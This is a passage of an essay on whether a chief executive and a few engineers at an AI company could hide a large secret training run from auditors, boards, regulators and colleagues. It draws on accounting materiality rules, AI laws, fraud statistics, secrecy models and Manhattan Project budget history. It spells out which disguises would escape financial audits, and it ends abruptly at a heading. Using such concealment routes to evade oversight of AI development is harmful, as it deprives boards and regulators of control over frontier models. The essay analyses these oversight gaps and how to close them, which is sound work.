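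The audit committee's independence matters more at Anthropic than at most companies because the founders have so much power elsewhere. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on the board, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs it. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors. Nasdaq exempts companies under such majority control from several of its rules on independent directors, but after a short grace period for new listings, the audit committee must still consist of people independent of management. An employee worried about the chief executive could therefore take the concern to the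 committee.

### How large an error has to be

An audit aims to find material errors. The American standards take their definition of "material" from the Supreme Court, which has held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the total mix of information. Neither the court nor the standards give a percentage, so auditors use rules of thumb. Two common ones are 5% of profit before tax and 0.5% to 1% of revenue.

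Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). One percent of that is about $163 million. The large run estimated earlier, at $0.8 billion, is about five times that amount, and the small run is a tenth of that amount.

Profit is a poor measure here because Anthropic's net loss mostly reflects a rise in the value of notes that investors can exchange for shares. That rise accounted for $94 billion of the $104 billion net loss for the nine months to September. The operating loss, which excludes it, was $1.26 billion.

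| Rule of thumb | First half of 2026 | Nine months to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of revenue | $81 million | $166 million |
| 1% of revenue | $163 million | $332 million |
| 5% of the operating loss | $35 million | $63 million |
| 5% of the net loss | $4.0 billion | $5.2 billion |

The figure in the last row is absurdly high, since an auditor using it would treat an error six times the cost of the large run as unimportant. An auditor would more likely use revenue. The large run costs more than every other figure in the table, and the small run costs less than any of them.

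The annual audit covers the whole year, which makes the thresholds higher still. If fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third quarter's $17 billion, revenue for 2026 would be about $50 billion, and 1% of that is $500 million. Auditors also set an amount below which they don't record errors, often about 5% of the materiality figure. Here that would be $25 million, so they might not even record an error the size of the small run. At a bigger company, the large run could also fall below the materiality threshold. Alphabet, which owns Google, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, and 0.5% of that is $1.75 billion.

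In Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 (1999), the SEC's staff warned companies not to rely on such percentages alone. The bulletin accepts 5% as a starting point but says that a smaller error can be material because of its nature, for example if it turns a loss into a profit, increases managers' pay or conceals an unlawful transaction. It notes that even the popular version of the 5% rule makes an exception for self-dealing by senior management.

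### Why an audit can miss a billion-dollar run

All of these thresholds measure errors in the accounts, and a hidden run need not cause one. If the company did the large run on chips it had contracted for and recorded the cost as research and development, the accounts would be correct and the auditors would be right to approve them. The company owed the money, paid the right supplier, and put the cost in the right category.

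The cover story makes this easier. The four engineers claim to be preparing text for next year's product, which is also research and development, so the job belongs on the same line of the accounts whether or not they are telling the truth. Someone checking that line doesn't have to determine what the job was. The same would be true if they called it a scaling experiment, a failed run or a large evaluation of a new model.

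American standards require auditors to look for fraud, and specifically to consider the risk that senior managers will override the company's own controls, as the chief executive in the invented scene does. But the standard on fraud covers only acts that make the accounts materially wrong. In practice, auditors look for unusual accounting entries, biased estimates and large transactions without a business purpose, so an order to four engineers to keep quiet falls outside their checks.

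The size of the run affects whether colleagues notice it, but makes little difference to the audit. If the company records the cost honestly, the entry is not an error, whether the run cost $16 million or $0.8 billion.

### What would make it an error or an offence

The simplest mistake would be for the engineers to disguise the run as inference for customers, because the accountants would then add its cost to cost of revenue. At Anthropic in the first half of 2026, this would have raised the cost of serving customers from $2.38 billion to about $3.2 billion and cut the share of revenue left after those costs from 85% to about 80%. Investors watch that share closely, so the error would be material, and an analyst might ask why each answer had become more expensive to produce. A careful conspirator would therefore avoid labeling the run as customer inference, even though inference is otherwise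 a good disguise.

Accounting rules also let companies treat some spending on software as an asset and spread the cost over several years. If a company did this with its spending on the project whose name the engineers borrowed, its accounts would include an asset that didn't exist. A chief executive who rented chips through a sham supplier would create false invoices, which auditors have much more practice finding.

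The purpose of the run could matter even when the amount doesn't. If the chief executive wanted the model for personal use, the compute might count as a perk. Listed companies have long had to disclose their top executives' perks once these exceed $10,000 in total, and the small run would cost 1,600 times that. Similar rules cover deals between a company and businesses that its executives own. Accountants wouldn't find such a perk by looking at the totals, but anyone who learned of the run another way could report a kind of violation that lawyers and regulators already understand.

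The Securities Exchange Act requires companies with publicly traded shares to keep books that reflect their transactions and assets accurately and "in reasonable detail". It also forbids anyone to knowingly falsify those books, whatever the amount. A false project name in the scheduler might be only a label on a computer job, but once the company uses the scheduler's figures to divide its costs, there is a good argument that the label has become part of the books. A separate rule prohibits directors and officers from misleading the auditors about anything material. The chief executive and chief financial officer must also certify that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about any fraud, material or not, by managers or by other employees with a significant role in the company's controls over its accounts.

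Those controls, legally called internal control over financial reporting, are the procedures that keep the accounts right. Under the SEC's definition, they are meant to prevent or detect unauthorised use of the company's assets only when that use could have a material effect on the financial statements. A hidden run on chips already paid for has no such effect. Courts may also read the law narrowly. In 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed the SEC's claim that weak cybersecurity at the software company SolarWinds was a failure of accounting controls, because the statute concerns financial accounting. A scheduler that lets an engineer run a job under any name is probably closer to a cybersecurity problem than to an accounting one.

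Whether the run broke a control depends on who had the authority to approve it. If the rules let the chief executive assign chips to any project, he authorised the run and broke no control. If the board requires its approval for every training run above a certain size, the same act violates a written rule. Under the standard on internal control, fraud of any size by senior management is a sign of a material weakness, the most serious kind of failure, which the company must disclose. If someone could show that the chief executive had deceived the board to evade the rule, the auditors couldn't easily treat the violation as trivial.

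The auditors won't examine Anthropic's controls for some time. A newly listed company normally doesn't have to assess its controls until its second annual report, and the auditors' opinion on them comes no earlier than that. For Anthropic, this would mean early 2028. Small and medium-sized companies can delay the auditors' opinion for up to five years after listing, but Anthropic's registration statement shows that it doesn't qualify.

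The audit committee can already hire an accounting firm to carry out agreed-upon procedures, in which the client lists specific checks and the firm reports what it finds. The committee could use them to check the suppliers' records against the list of approved projects. This work is separate from an audit of the accounts, and no rule requires anyone to order it.

### What a prospectus reveals

Outsiders can learn a great deal about Anthropic's compute spending from its filing. Compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion over nine months, of which about $9.9 billion fell in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half of the year. The large run would have made up about 9% of compute spending in the first half, and would make up 8% of it in the third quarter.

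The filing gives much less detail about how the chips were used. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic assigns chips from a common pool to wherever they are most productive, but the company doesn't explain how it divides their cost. The accounts give only a total for research and development, which includes both failed experiments and successful runs. A reader would need the cost of each project to spot a strange one, and no company in the industry publishes that.

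SEC staff review a prospectus before the company may sell shares, and according to National Law Review they can ask for clearer accounting policies, more financial detail or evidence for a claim. Its analysis of Anthropic's drafts shows that a table of contractual obligations stayed blank through five confidential amendments and the first public filing, while its categories changed. Anthropic didn't fill it in until 2 November. The change of categories may reflect the SEC's questions, although companies also revise their drafts for other reasons. Either way, the staff were examining what Anthropic owed, and nothing suggests that they asked what it had trained. According to the prospectus's cover, the SEC hasn't passed judgement on the document's accuracy. The half-year and nine-month figures in such a document are also usually unaudited.

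A company can choose to name a training run in its prospectus. Willison (2026) quotes a passage in which SpaceX told investors that it was training a model called Grok 5 at Colossus II. SpaceX had a commercial reason to mention it, since a new model makes a company look more valuable. New accounting rules for financial years that start after 15 December 2026 will require listed companies to break down their expenses further, into categories such as wages and depreciation, but none of the new categories covers what a company used its computers for.

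### What OpenAI has to show, and to whom

OpenAI has disclosed much less to the public. Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, and Hindustan Times reports that it has postponed the listing until next year. Its 2025 accounts are public only through Ed Zitron's reporting. According to capefearadvisors, they show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. A threshold of one percent of revenue would be $131 million for OpenAI. The large run would cost six times that amount, and the small run about an eighth of it.

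As a private company, OpenAI has to show its figures mainly to its directors, auditors, tax authorities, and any investors and lenders that have negotiated to see them. Large investors can insist on detailed reports, but they tend to ask about revenue and cash. SEC staff can also question the confidential draft registration statement. AllMind notes that a company must publish its drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors, so readers will eventually be able to compare the versions.

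The laws on false books, executive certifications and independent audit committees generally apply only once a company has publicly registered its securities. Until OpenAI does so, an employee there who discovered a false project name would have fewer laws to rely on than one at Anthropic. This makes little practical difference to detecting a hidden run, though, because auditors of listed companies don't check what the chips computed either.

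### Rules and audits aimed at models

Lawmakers have begun to demand information about AI models themselves, and most of the new rules begin with a list that the developer supplies. Whether this helps depends on the distinction auditors make between existence and completeness. An auditor with a list of the goods in a warehouse can check that each item exists by going to look at it. Checking that the list is complete is harder, because she has to search the warehouse for goods that aren't on it.

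The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The large run is fifty times over the threshold, and the small run is exactly at it. But the act applies mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those still in research and development. A recital, a passage explaining the law's purpose, suggests that a model used only for a company's own internal processes may also be exempt if it isn't essential to a product for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A secret model that five people use might therefore never come under the act. If it did, the Commission could act on its own initiative, but someone would first have to tell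 it about the undeclared model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, addresses the problem more directly. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which includes the large run but not the small one. When a developer modifies a model, the compute used to train the original also counts toward the threshold. A half-million-dollar retraining job that accountants would be unlikely to notice would therefore produce a frontier model under the law if the original had used enough compute.

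Most of what developers must publish under SB 53 is due when they release a model. But large developers must also regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The employees who write the summary can assess only the models they know about, so a hidden model would be missing from it. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, about a sixteenth of the cost of the small run.

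SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which may be its most useful provision here. A large developer must provide an anonymous channel for reports of serious danger and pass the reports to its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses. This deals with the problem that complaints normally go up to the chief executive. However, the protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. That would include a safety researcher who heard about the run, but it is doubtful that it would include the cluster engineers and accountants who are more likely to come across it.

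New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law, with a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents and a new state office to supervise developers. Developers have to register with the state, which learns from registration which companies train frontier models but not how many models they train.

Illinois's SB 315 would add an annual audit from 2028, in which an outsider would ask the company for evidence. What the auditor finds will depend on the scope of the audit. An auditor who checks whether the company followed its own safety rules for each of its models will start from the company's inventory, which won't include the hidden model. One who may also ask for cluster logs and storage records could test whether the inventory is complete. A company could finish a 100-day run between annual audits, but the logs and the trained model would still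 exist unless somebody had removed them.

The heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. As written, it comes closest to filling the gaps in a financial audit, because a board committee with its own auditor could ask about the chips directly. But the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, and the companies will largely decide what the auditor examines. A chief executive planning a secret run would have a reason to keep the audit narrow.

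Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei proposed this in September as the first of three steps towards slower development, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus shows that it will take this step on its own, while the other two steps would need the whole industry.

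An embedded evaluator has advantages that regulators and accountants lack. She is there every day, so a run can't be timed to avoid her. She knows what a training job looks like, and she may hear a researcher complain that 3,300 chips are missing. But evaluators usually get access to models in order to test them, and that access doesn't reveal a model that nobody has offered for testing. The company can also deny her clearance for the secret project, as it does with many of its own employees. METR, whose staff do this kind of work, couldn't rule out unauthorised AI agents at four leading companies, so an evaluator with similar access could hardly rule out a run that the chief executive was hiding.

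To find debts that a company has left out of its accounts, financial auditors start with the payments it made after the end of the year and statements from its suppliers, rather than the company's own list of debts, and check what each one was for. An evaluator or state auditor could check suppliers' records of chip-hours in the same way. Embedded evaluators could do this continuously if the companies gave them read-only access to the scheduler and storage logs, and if they could report gaps to the board without going through management. None of the laws described here clearly requires this. As with any register of compute, the small run would go undetected unless the records were almost perfect or the evaluator happened to ask about the right project.

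## How concealment in organisations usually ends: the statistics

Nobody has counted hidden training runs, but investigators have counted workplace frauds, in which an insider similarly misuses an employer's property and lies about it. The best-known collection is *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. ACFE members described 2,402 cases they investigated in 143 countries between January 2024 and September 2025.

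Tips led to the discovery of 43% of these frauds. Internal auditors found 15%, managers found 13% in routine reviews, and outside auditors found 2%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they exposed nearly a quarter of all frauds, roughly ten times as many as outside auditors did. Customers and vendors supplied about another third. An AI company's customers and suppliers would rarely have reason to suspect a hidden run, so almost all tips about one would have to come from staff.

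Half of the frauds lasted at least 12 months before anyone found them. Those committed by senior people lasted much longer and cost more.

| Who committed the fraud | Share of cases | Median time to discovery | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 41% | 8 months | $50,000 |
| Managers | 41% | 14 months | $125,000 |
| Owners and executives | 16% | 23 months | $475,000 |

The small run would take 100 days, about a seventh of the 23 months that a typical executive's fraud lasts. A chief executive who kept the run hidden that long could use the model for more than a year and a half before being discovered.

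Part of the reason is probably that people take complaints to their superiors. Whistleblowers who didn't use a formal channel most often went to their direct supervisor. Even after discovery, the board of directors heard about only a quarter of the cases, though many were petty thefts that few boards would want to discuss. The median fraud lasted 11 months in organisations with a hotline or another formal channel, compared with 17 months elsewhere. Organisations that set up hotlines probably also have better auditors and managers, so the hotline may not explain the whole difference.

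The survey is only a rough guide to AI companies. A hidden training run uses machines that stay where they are, so nothing goes missing as it does when someone steals a laptop. Only 15 of the perpetrators worked in research and development. ACFE also warns that its cases don't represent all fraud, since its members can describe only detected frauds.

### Frauds that nobody found

Big companies' frauds against their investors are closer to a chief executive deceiving a board. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that investors, auditors and the SEC couldn't be relied on to detect fraud, and that employees, journalists and industry regulators detected much of it. An earlier version of the paper (2007) credited employees with 19% of the discoveries, industry regulators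 with 16%, journalists and auditors with 14% each, and the SEC with 6%.

Auditors did much better here than in the ACFE survey, probably because these frauds tended to involve false accounts, and auditors are trained to examine accounts. People and bodies with an explicit duty to look for fraud found 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and slightly more than half afterwards.

Like ACFE's, these figures cover only frauds that came to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many didn't, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors in 2002 and came under closer scrutiny, which made existing frauds more likely to come out.

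Suppose, using invented figures, that frauds normally come to light at 3 in every 100 companies, but at 9 in every 100 of Andersen's former clients, which came under closer scrutiny. If those clients were no more dishonest than other companies, then at least 9 in every 100 companies were committing fraud, and normal scrutiny catches at most a third of them. One-third is the study's actual finding. The true share is probably lower, because even the closer scrutiny must have missed some frauds. But if Andersen's clients were unusually dishonest, the method exaggerates how much fraud stays hidden elsewhere.

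The study also estimates that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. If only a third of frauds come to light, and employees expose about a fifth of those, then employees expose about 6% of all frauds. This figure is rough because it combines two studies with different samples, but it suggests that even employees, who expose more frauds than any other group, fail to expose most of them.

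### How long a group can keep a secret

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how quickly a secret comes out as the number of people who know it grows. He wanted to show that vast conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, couldn't have lasted. In his model, each person has the same small chance, p, of revealing the secret in any one year, whether by accident or on purpose, and one leak is enough to end it. If N people know, the chance that at least one of them talks in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a constant rate, so the chance that the secret has come out after t years is:

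L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

He estimated p from three secrets that came out: PRISM, an internet surveillance programme at the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. PRISM gave the lowest value, about 4 in a million per person per year (4.09 × 10⁻⁶), based on 30,000 people and six years. At that rate, a secret known to 2,521 people has about a 1% chance of being revealed by one of them in a given year, and a 5% chance within five years.

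For the chief executive and the four engineers, the same formula gives a chance of about 1 in 180,000 that the secret comes out during the 100-day run. The value of p from the FBI case is sixty times higher and raises the chance to about 1 in 3,000. But the model must underestimate leaks at AI companies. With the PRISM value, the chance of a leak in 100 days would be only 0.6% even if all 5,300 of Anthropic's employees knew, yet half a dozen people spoke to Fortune about OpenAI's broken promise to a single team.

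The main problem is that Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff as knowing about PRISM, although most of them probably didn't. If only 300 people knew, p would be a hundred times higher. Grimes deliberately made his assumptions as generous to the conspirators as possible. That suited his purpose, because a conspiracy theory that fails on generous assumptions would also fail on realistic ones. But it means that five people can't use the model to conclude that they won't be caught.

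His choice of cases has the opposite effect. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) points out that Grimes used only exposed secrets, and that nobody knows how many others people have kept. Suppose 100 groups each keep a secret for six years, and ten of the secrets come out at the end. Grimes's method would use only those ten and give a leak rate of about 12% a year, when the true rate is under 2%. The Andersen study got round this problem because an outside event suddenly exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Grimes had no such event, so we can't tell whether his two biases cancel out.

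Hagen also doubts that a single leak is enough. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, described the NSA's access to customers' data in 2006, but little changed until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. A secret may also need to last only until it has served its purpose, which for a hidden run might be the day its owner starts using the model.

Hagen also repeats an objection by the philosopher Dentith that matters more for a training run. The people who exposed Grimes's three secrets worked at the institutions concerned and found out what others were doing, but were not conspirators themselves. To estimate how long a hidden run would stay secret, we should therefore count everyone who might come across it, as well as the five people who agreed to hide it.

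Grimes also made a mathematical error. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, noticed it in his calculations for groups that shrink as members die. His graphs showed the chance that a secret had come out falling over time, which is impossible, because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed this by adding up the changing leak rate over the whole period:

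L = 1 − exp(−∫φ(t) dt), where φ(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^N(t)

The correction didn't affect his results for groups of constant size, such as the group of 2,521 people. Another commenter objected that nobody could estimate a general value of p from three cases when one gave a value more than fifty times the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

The formula caps expected leaks at one per unit of time, however many people know the secret. The estimate for a large group therefore depends on whether we count in years or weeks, though the choice makes almost no difference for a group of five. In 2016 Grimes counted in years and calculated that 714,000 drug-company employees could hide a cure for cancer for 3.17 years before the chance of exposure reached 95%. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, counted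 in weeks, which would cut the time for the same employees to about 13 months.

The ACFE survey gives a reason to doubt that the number of conspirators matters as much as the model suggests, because the median fraud lasted 12 months whether it involved one person, two people, or three or more. If most frauds came out because one of the fraudsters talked, the larger groups should have been caught sooner. Larger groups may be better at getting round controls, which would hide part of the effect, but the figures fit Dentith's point that the people around a secret are often the ones who expose it.

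### Seeing and understanding

Colleagues who understand what they see are therefore more likely to expose a hidden training run than an audit of the accounts is, since the accounts can be correct even when the run is hidden. Compartmentalisation weakens this safeguard, because a senior researcher who would recognise the job at once may not have permission to see it.

Colleagues might still expose hidden runs less often than they expose fraud. An accountant who finds a payment to a fake company knows that something is wrong, but a confidential project with a vague name may be legitimate. An engineer who finds one would see a problem only if she suspected that the directors didn't know about it, and she usually has no way to check. If she reports it and is wrong, she has leaked a company secret.

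### What protects employees who speak up

Employees take a risk when they report a suspicion. *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (Business Ethics, 2010) reports the conclusion of Dyck and his colleagues that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing". The exception was fraud against the government, because American law lets whistleblowers claim a share of the money it recovers. The SEC now also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in larger cases. But if the company recorded the cost of a hidden run honestly, the SEC might have no penalty to collect, and so no reward to pay.

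Confidentiality agreements are another deterrent. AI companies have good reasons to use them, since a leaked training method could be very valuable to a competitor, but some go beyond protecting trade secrets. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms after the report. An agreement like that would deter the people most likely to reveal a hidden run, those who had resigned over it.

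California's SB 53 now limits such agreements. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that a company may not adopt or enforce any policy or contract that prevents employees from disclosing what they have reasonable cause to believe is a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Employees can go to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over them or a colleague with authority to investigate. The law doesn't mention journalists. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) lists kinds of retaliation that can get a company into trouble, including dismissal, demotion, pay cuts, harassment and transfer to an undesirable job.

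The main difficulty is the definition of a catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) gives as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who discovers that 3,300 chips are running under a false name has no evidence of such a risk. Under the law, a model deceiving its developer is a serious safety incident if this makes a catastrophe more likely, but a chief executive deceiving the board is not.

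Staff whose jobs don't involve safety have a different route. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that breaking SB 53 violates California law, so the state's ordinary whistleblower rules protect any employee who reports it. If the company left the hidden model out of the risk summary it must send to the state, an engineer could therefore report the omission. But she would first have to know what the summary contained, and few engineers are likely to. LawAI also notes that the rules cover only people whose employment contracts are under California law, so a colleague in the London office might have no protection.

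The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act also forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the SEC's rules. It would probably protect an accountant at Anthropic who reported a false project name in the cost records, but not yet an accountant at OpenAI.

The anonymous channel that SB 53 requires may be the most practical option for safety staff, because it can get a report to the directors without the chief executive's help. The company must also update the whistleblower every month on its investigation, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. This would make it harder to bury a complaint, although the company would still be investigating itself. From January 2027, the attorney general must also publish yearly summaries of whistleblower reports, according to Fisher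 Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These should give outsiders some idea of how often AI workers go to the state, but probably not how often they complain only inside the company.

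## The Manhattan Project and the secret budgets that followed

During the Second World War, the United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Most members of Congress who voted for the money did not know what it was for. The surviving records show how officials hid the money and how much help they needed.

### How the money got through Congress

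At first the bomb project needed little money. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) describes the Uranium Committee, which investigated whether a bomb was possible. The committee worked inside the Bureau of Standards, a small government physics laboratory, and cost so little that Congress never heard of it. After the Army took over in 1942, General Leslie Groves, the project's director, used money that Congress had already given the War Department, so he needed no new vote. Similarly, a hidden training run on chips a company has already reserved would need no new invoice. By 1944 the existing money was no longer enough, and the War Department had to ask Congress for more.

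Groves later explained that officials concealed these requests inside others. Most of the money came from two lines in the Army's budget, "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production". Large sums under either heading could still prompt questions, so early in 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, went through the project's finances with the three leaders of the House of Representatives. General George Marshall explained its place in the war plans, and the scientist Vannevar Bush described what the weapon could do. The leaders agreed to finance the project and keep it secret from other members. Sam Rayburn, the speaker, would learn in advance where in the bill the money was, and the three would tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those items. Four senators were also briefed, so seven of the 531 members of Congress knew.

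Pry uses these facts to correct historians who write that Congress was not informed. In his view, the project depended on congressional leaders, who cooperated largely because they trusted Stimson. He quotes a story Senator Millard Tydings told in 1947, in which Marshall asked a committee for a billion dollars and requested that nobody ask what it was for, and the committee asked whether a billion would be enough.

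Even seven people couldn't keep the secret completely. In an anecdote from Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Rayburn saw one of the seven talking to a reporter and looking guilty. Rayburn took the reporter aside and told him that a good American wouldn't write about it.

By the end of 1946 the project had spent $2.19 billion, about 0.7% of the roughly $296 billion that the war cost the United States. The same share of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 would be about $66 million, enough for four runs the size of the small one described earlier, or a twelfth of the large one. A project that looks enormous by itself can be a minor item in a big enough budget. For the same reason, a run's share of the fleet matters more than its size.

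### Overseers who asked questions

Harry Truman, then a senator, nearly exposed the project. He chaired a committee that investigated waste in war production, and in 1943 it began asking about a plant near Pasco, Washington, where the project was preparing to make plutonium. On 17 June Stimson told him by telephone that the plant was part of a very important secret development, and Truman agreed to leave it alone. A month later, though, he wrote to a judge in Washington state that he understood the plant would make a terrific explosion for a secret weapon.

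Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan, was harder to put off. *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) gives the War Department's side of the story. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, supervised the "Expediting Production" money, and early in 1944 he talked Engel out of inspecting the project for waste. When that budget line ran short in February 1945, Patterson asked a House subcommittee for permission to move other Army money into it. In a closed session, he said the project had already spent $1.2 billion and declined to answer several further questions. The subcommittee didn't object, but Engel, who sat on a different one, was angry when he heard how little the department would tell him.

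On 24 February Patterson and Groves met Engel and two of his colleagues. Patterson said he did not know the nature of the project himself, but assured them that Bush and other highly qualified people supported it, that some of the country's most capable companies were doing the work, and that Groves spent all his time on it. He also told Engel it had been indiscreet to dictate a letter about the project to a stenographer. Engel replied that he had a duty to ask what the War Department was buying, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

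Engel's colleagues suggested a compromise: a rough breakdown of the department's spending on land, roads, housing and factories might satisfy him for the time being. Patterson recommended this to Stimson the next day, because the House was due to debate the money that Wednesday. In the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves’s Interview*, Groves recalls spending most of an afternoon in Stimson's office drafting a letter to head off a speech by Engel about waste at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, while about a dozen people, including a senior general, waited to see Stimson. In May, Engel and four other congressmen finally toured Oak Ridge.

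Engel worried about waste, and the Army could truthfully give him figures for roads and houses without revealing what the factories would produce. An auditor who asks an AI company how much it spent on research is in a similar position, because the company can answer accurately without saying what the researchers trained. Patterson's role may be even closer to that of a company's finance chief. He asked for hundreds of millions of dollars for something he said he couldn't describe, and defended the request by citing the reputations of the people in charge.

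Truman got his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president. According to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, it lasted no more than 45 minutes. Groves noted with relief that the president, who had made his name investigating waste, showed no concern about the project's spending.

### What outsiders noticed

The Manhattan Project employed 120,000 people, by Patterson's count, and could not stay out of sight. The War Department had trouble finding enough workers, and members of Congress heard rumours from constituents about waste and expensive housing. In August 1945, *Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson* put the population of Oak Ridge alone at about 78,000. The site had been farmland three years earlier, and Pry writes that the government gave its more than 1,000 residents three weeks to leave.

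Officials in other departments saw some of the project's needs in great detail. The engineers at Y-12, one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, needed metal for magnet coils. Copper was scarce, so in August 1942 an Army colonel asked the Treasury to lend him 6,000 tons of silver. Oak Ridge Y-12 Plant's *Our Hidden Past* puts the eventual loan at 14,700 tons, worth $600 million, more than a quarter of what the whole project spent. The plant returned all but 67 tons after the war and kept the rest until 1970.

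Silver of that value needed careful bookkeeping. A 1980 schedule of government records for disposal, kept by the National Archives (1980), lists receipts and periodic statements from 1942 to 1969 of how many troy ounces the War Department owed. Treasury clerks outside Groves's control therefore had an exact record of one of the project's largest inputs, but they couldn't learn from the balance how the silver was being used. Similarly, a cloud provider that counts a customer's chip-hours knows how much computing the customer uses but not what it is for.

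The project's electricity use revealed equally little. Another uranium plant at Oak Ridge had its own power station with a capacity of 238 megawatts, almost exactly what the large run would draw on H100s. Workers knew that the plant used a great deal of power, but factories all over the country used a great deal in 1944, so the workers had no reason to think this one was special.

Groves kept even the workers from understanding the project by limiting each group to its own technical problem and keeping its results from the other groups. The University of California formally managed Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, but the university's president didn't know what the laboratory was doing, as the historian Alex Wellerstein told the New York radio station WQXR.

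### What the newspapers printed

The wartime Office of Censorship depended on editors' cooperation, since it could not fine or prosecute them. According to the Nuclear Museum, the office's director asked editors on 28 June 1943 not to mention atom smashing, atomic energy or anything similar. But the request revealed to editors across the country which subject the government cared about. Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*, a blog post on Groves's security measures, describes decoy words added to the list of terms to avoid to make it less informative.

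Wellerstein told WQXR that a major newspaper still violated the atomic censorship rules in some way every couple of weeks. The broadcast that Groves's staff considered most dangerous discussed the possibility of an atomic explosion. The presenter was reading someone else's script at a small local station that apparently hadn't checked it against the rules.

In *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, Wellerstein (2013) describes an article published in the *Cleveland Press* on 13 March 1944 that he considers the worst. John Raper, a columnist who had been on holiday in New Mexico, described a fenced city of 5,000 to 6,000 people called Los Alamos, guarded by soldiers with rifles. He named its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, and reported that no mechanic was allowed to finish a piece of work. He also repeated local guesses that Oppenheimer was making poison gas or explosives,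 the second of which was nearly right. Raper thought the most interesting story was about a beam that would stop the engines of German aircraft.

Groves kept other papers from following up the story, and for a while thought about having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he found out that Raper was in his sixties. The head of security at Los Alamos believed that Raper had collected gossip and looked up Oppenheimer in *Who's Who*. The Army officer in charge of the site reported this to Groves, along with a remark by the former head of a school there. The school's former head had said that everyone in Santa Fe, the nearest city, knew about some scientific project but had lost interest after several months without learning more.

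Army investigators found more than 1,500 leaks from the Manhattan Project, according to *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Aftergood, 2014), which cites the project's declassified official history. The history also lists about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage. Most of the leaks were probably careless talk. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South gave sermons that compared the energy in a tiny amount of uranium 235 with the greater power of God. Investigators traced the idea to a Bible college's pamphlet and decided that it was harmless.

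That is about one leak for every eighty of the workers Patterson counted. If the five people in the invented scene were equally careless over 100 days, the chance of any of them letting something slip would be just under 1%, assuming the 1,500 cases span about two years. Grimes's model of how long secrets last gives a far lower estimate, but it assumes that one leak ends a secret, and the Manhattan Project's secret survived about 1,500.

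### Who understood what they saw

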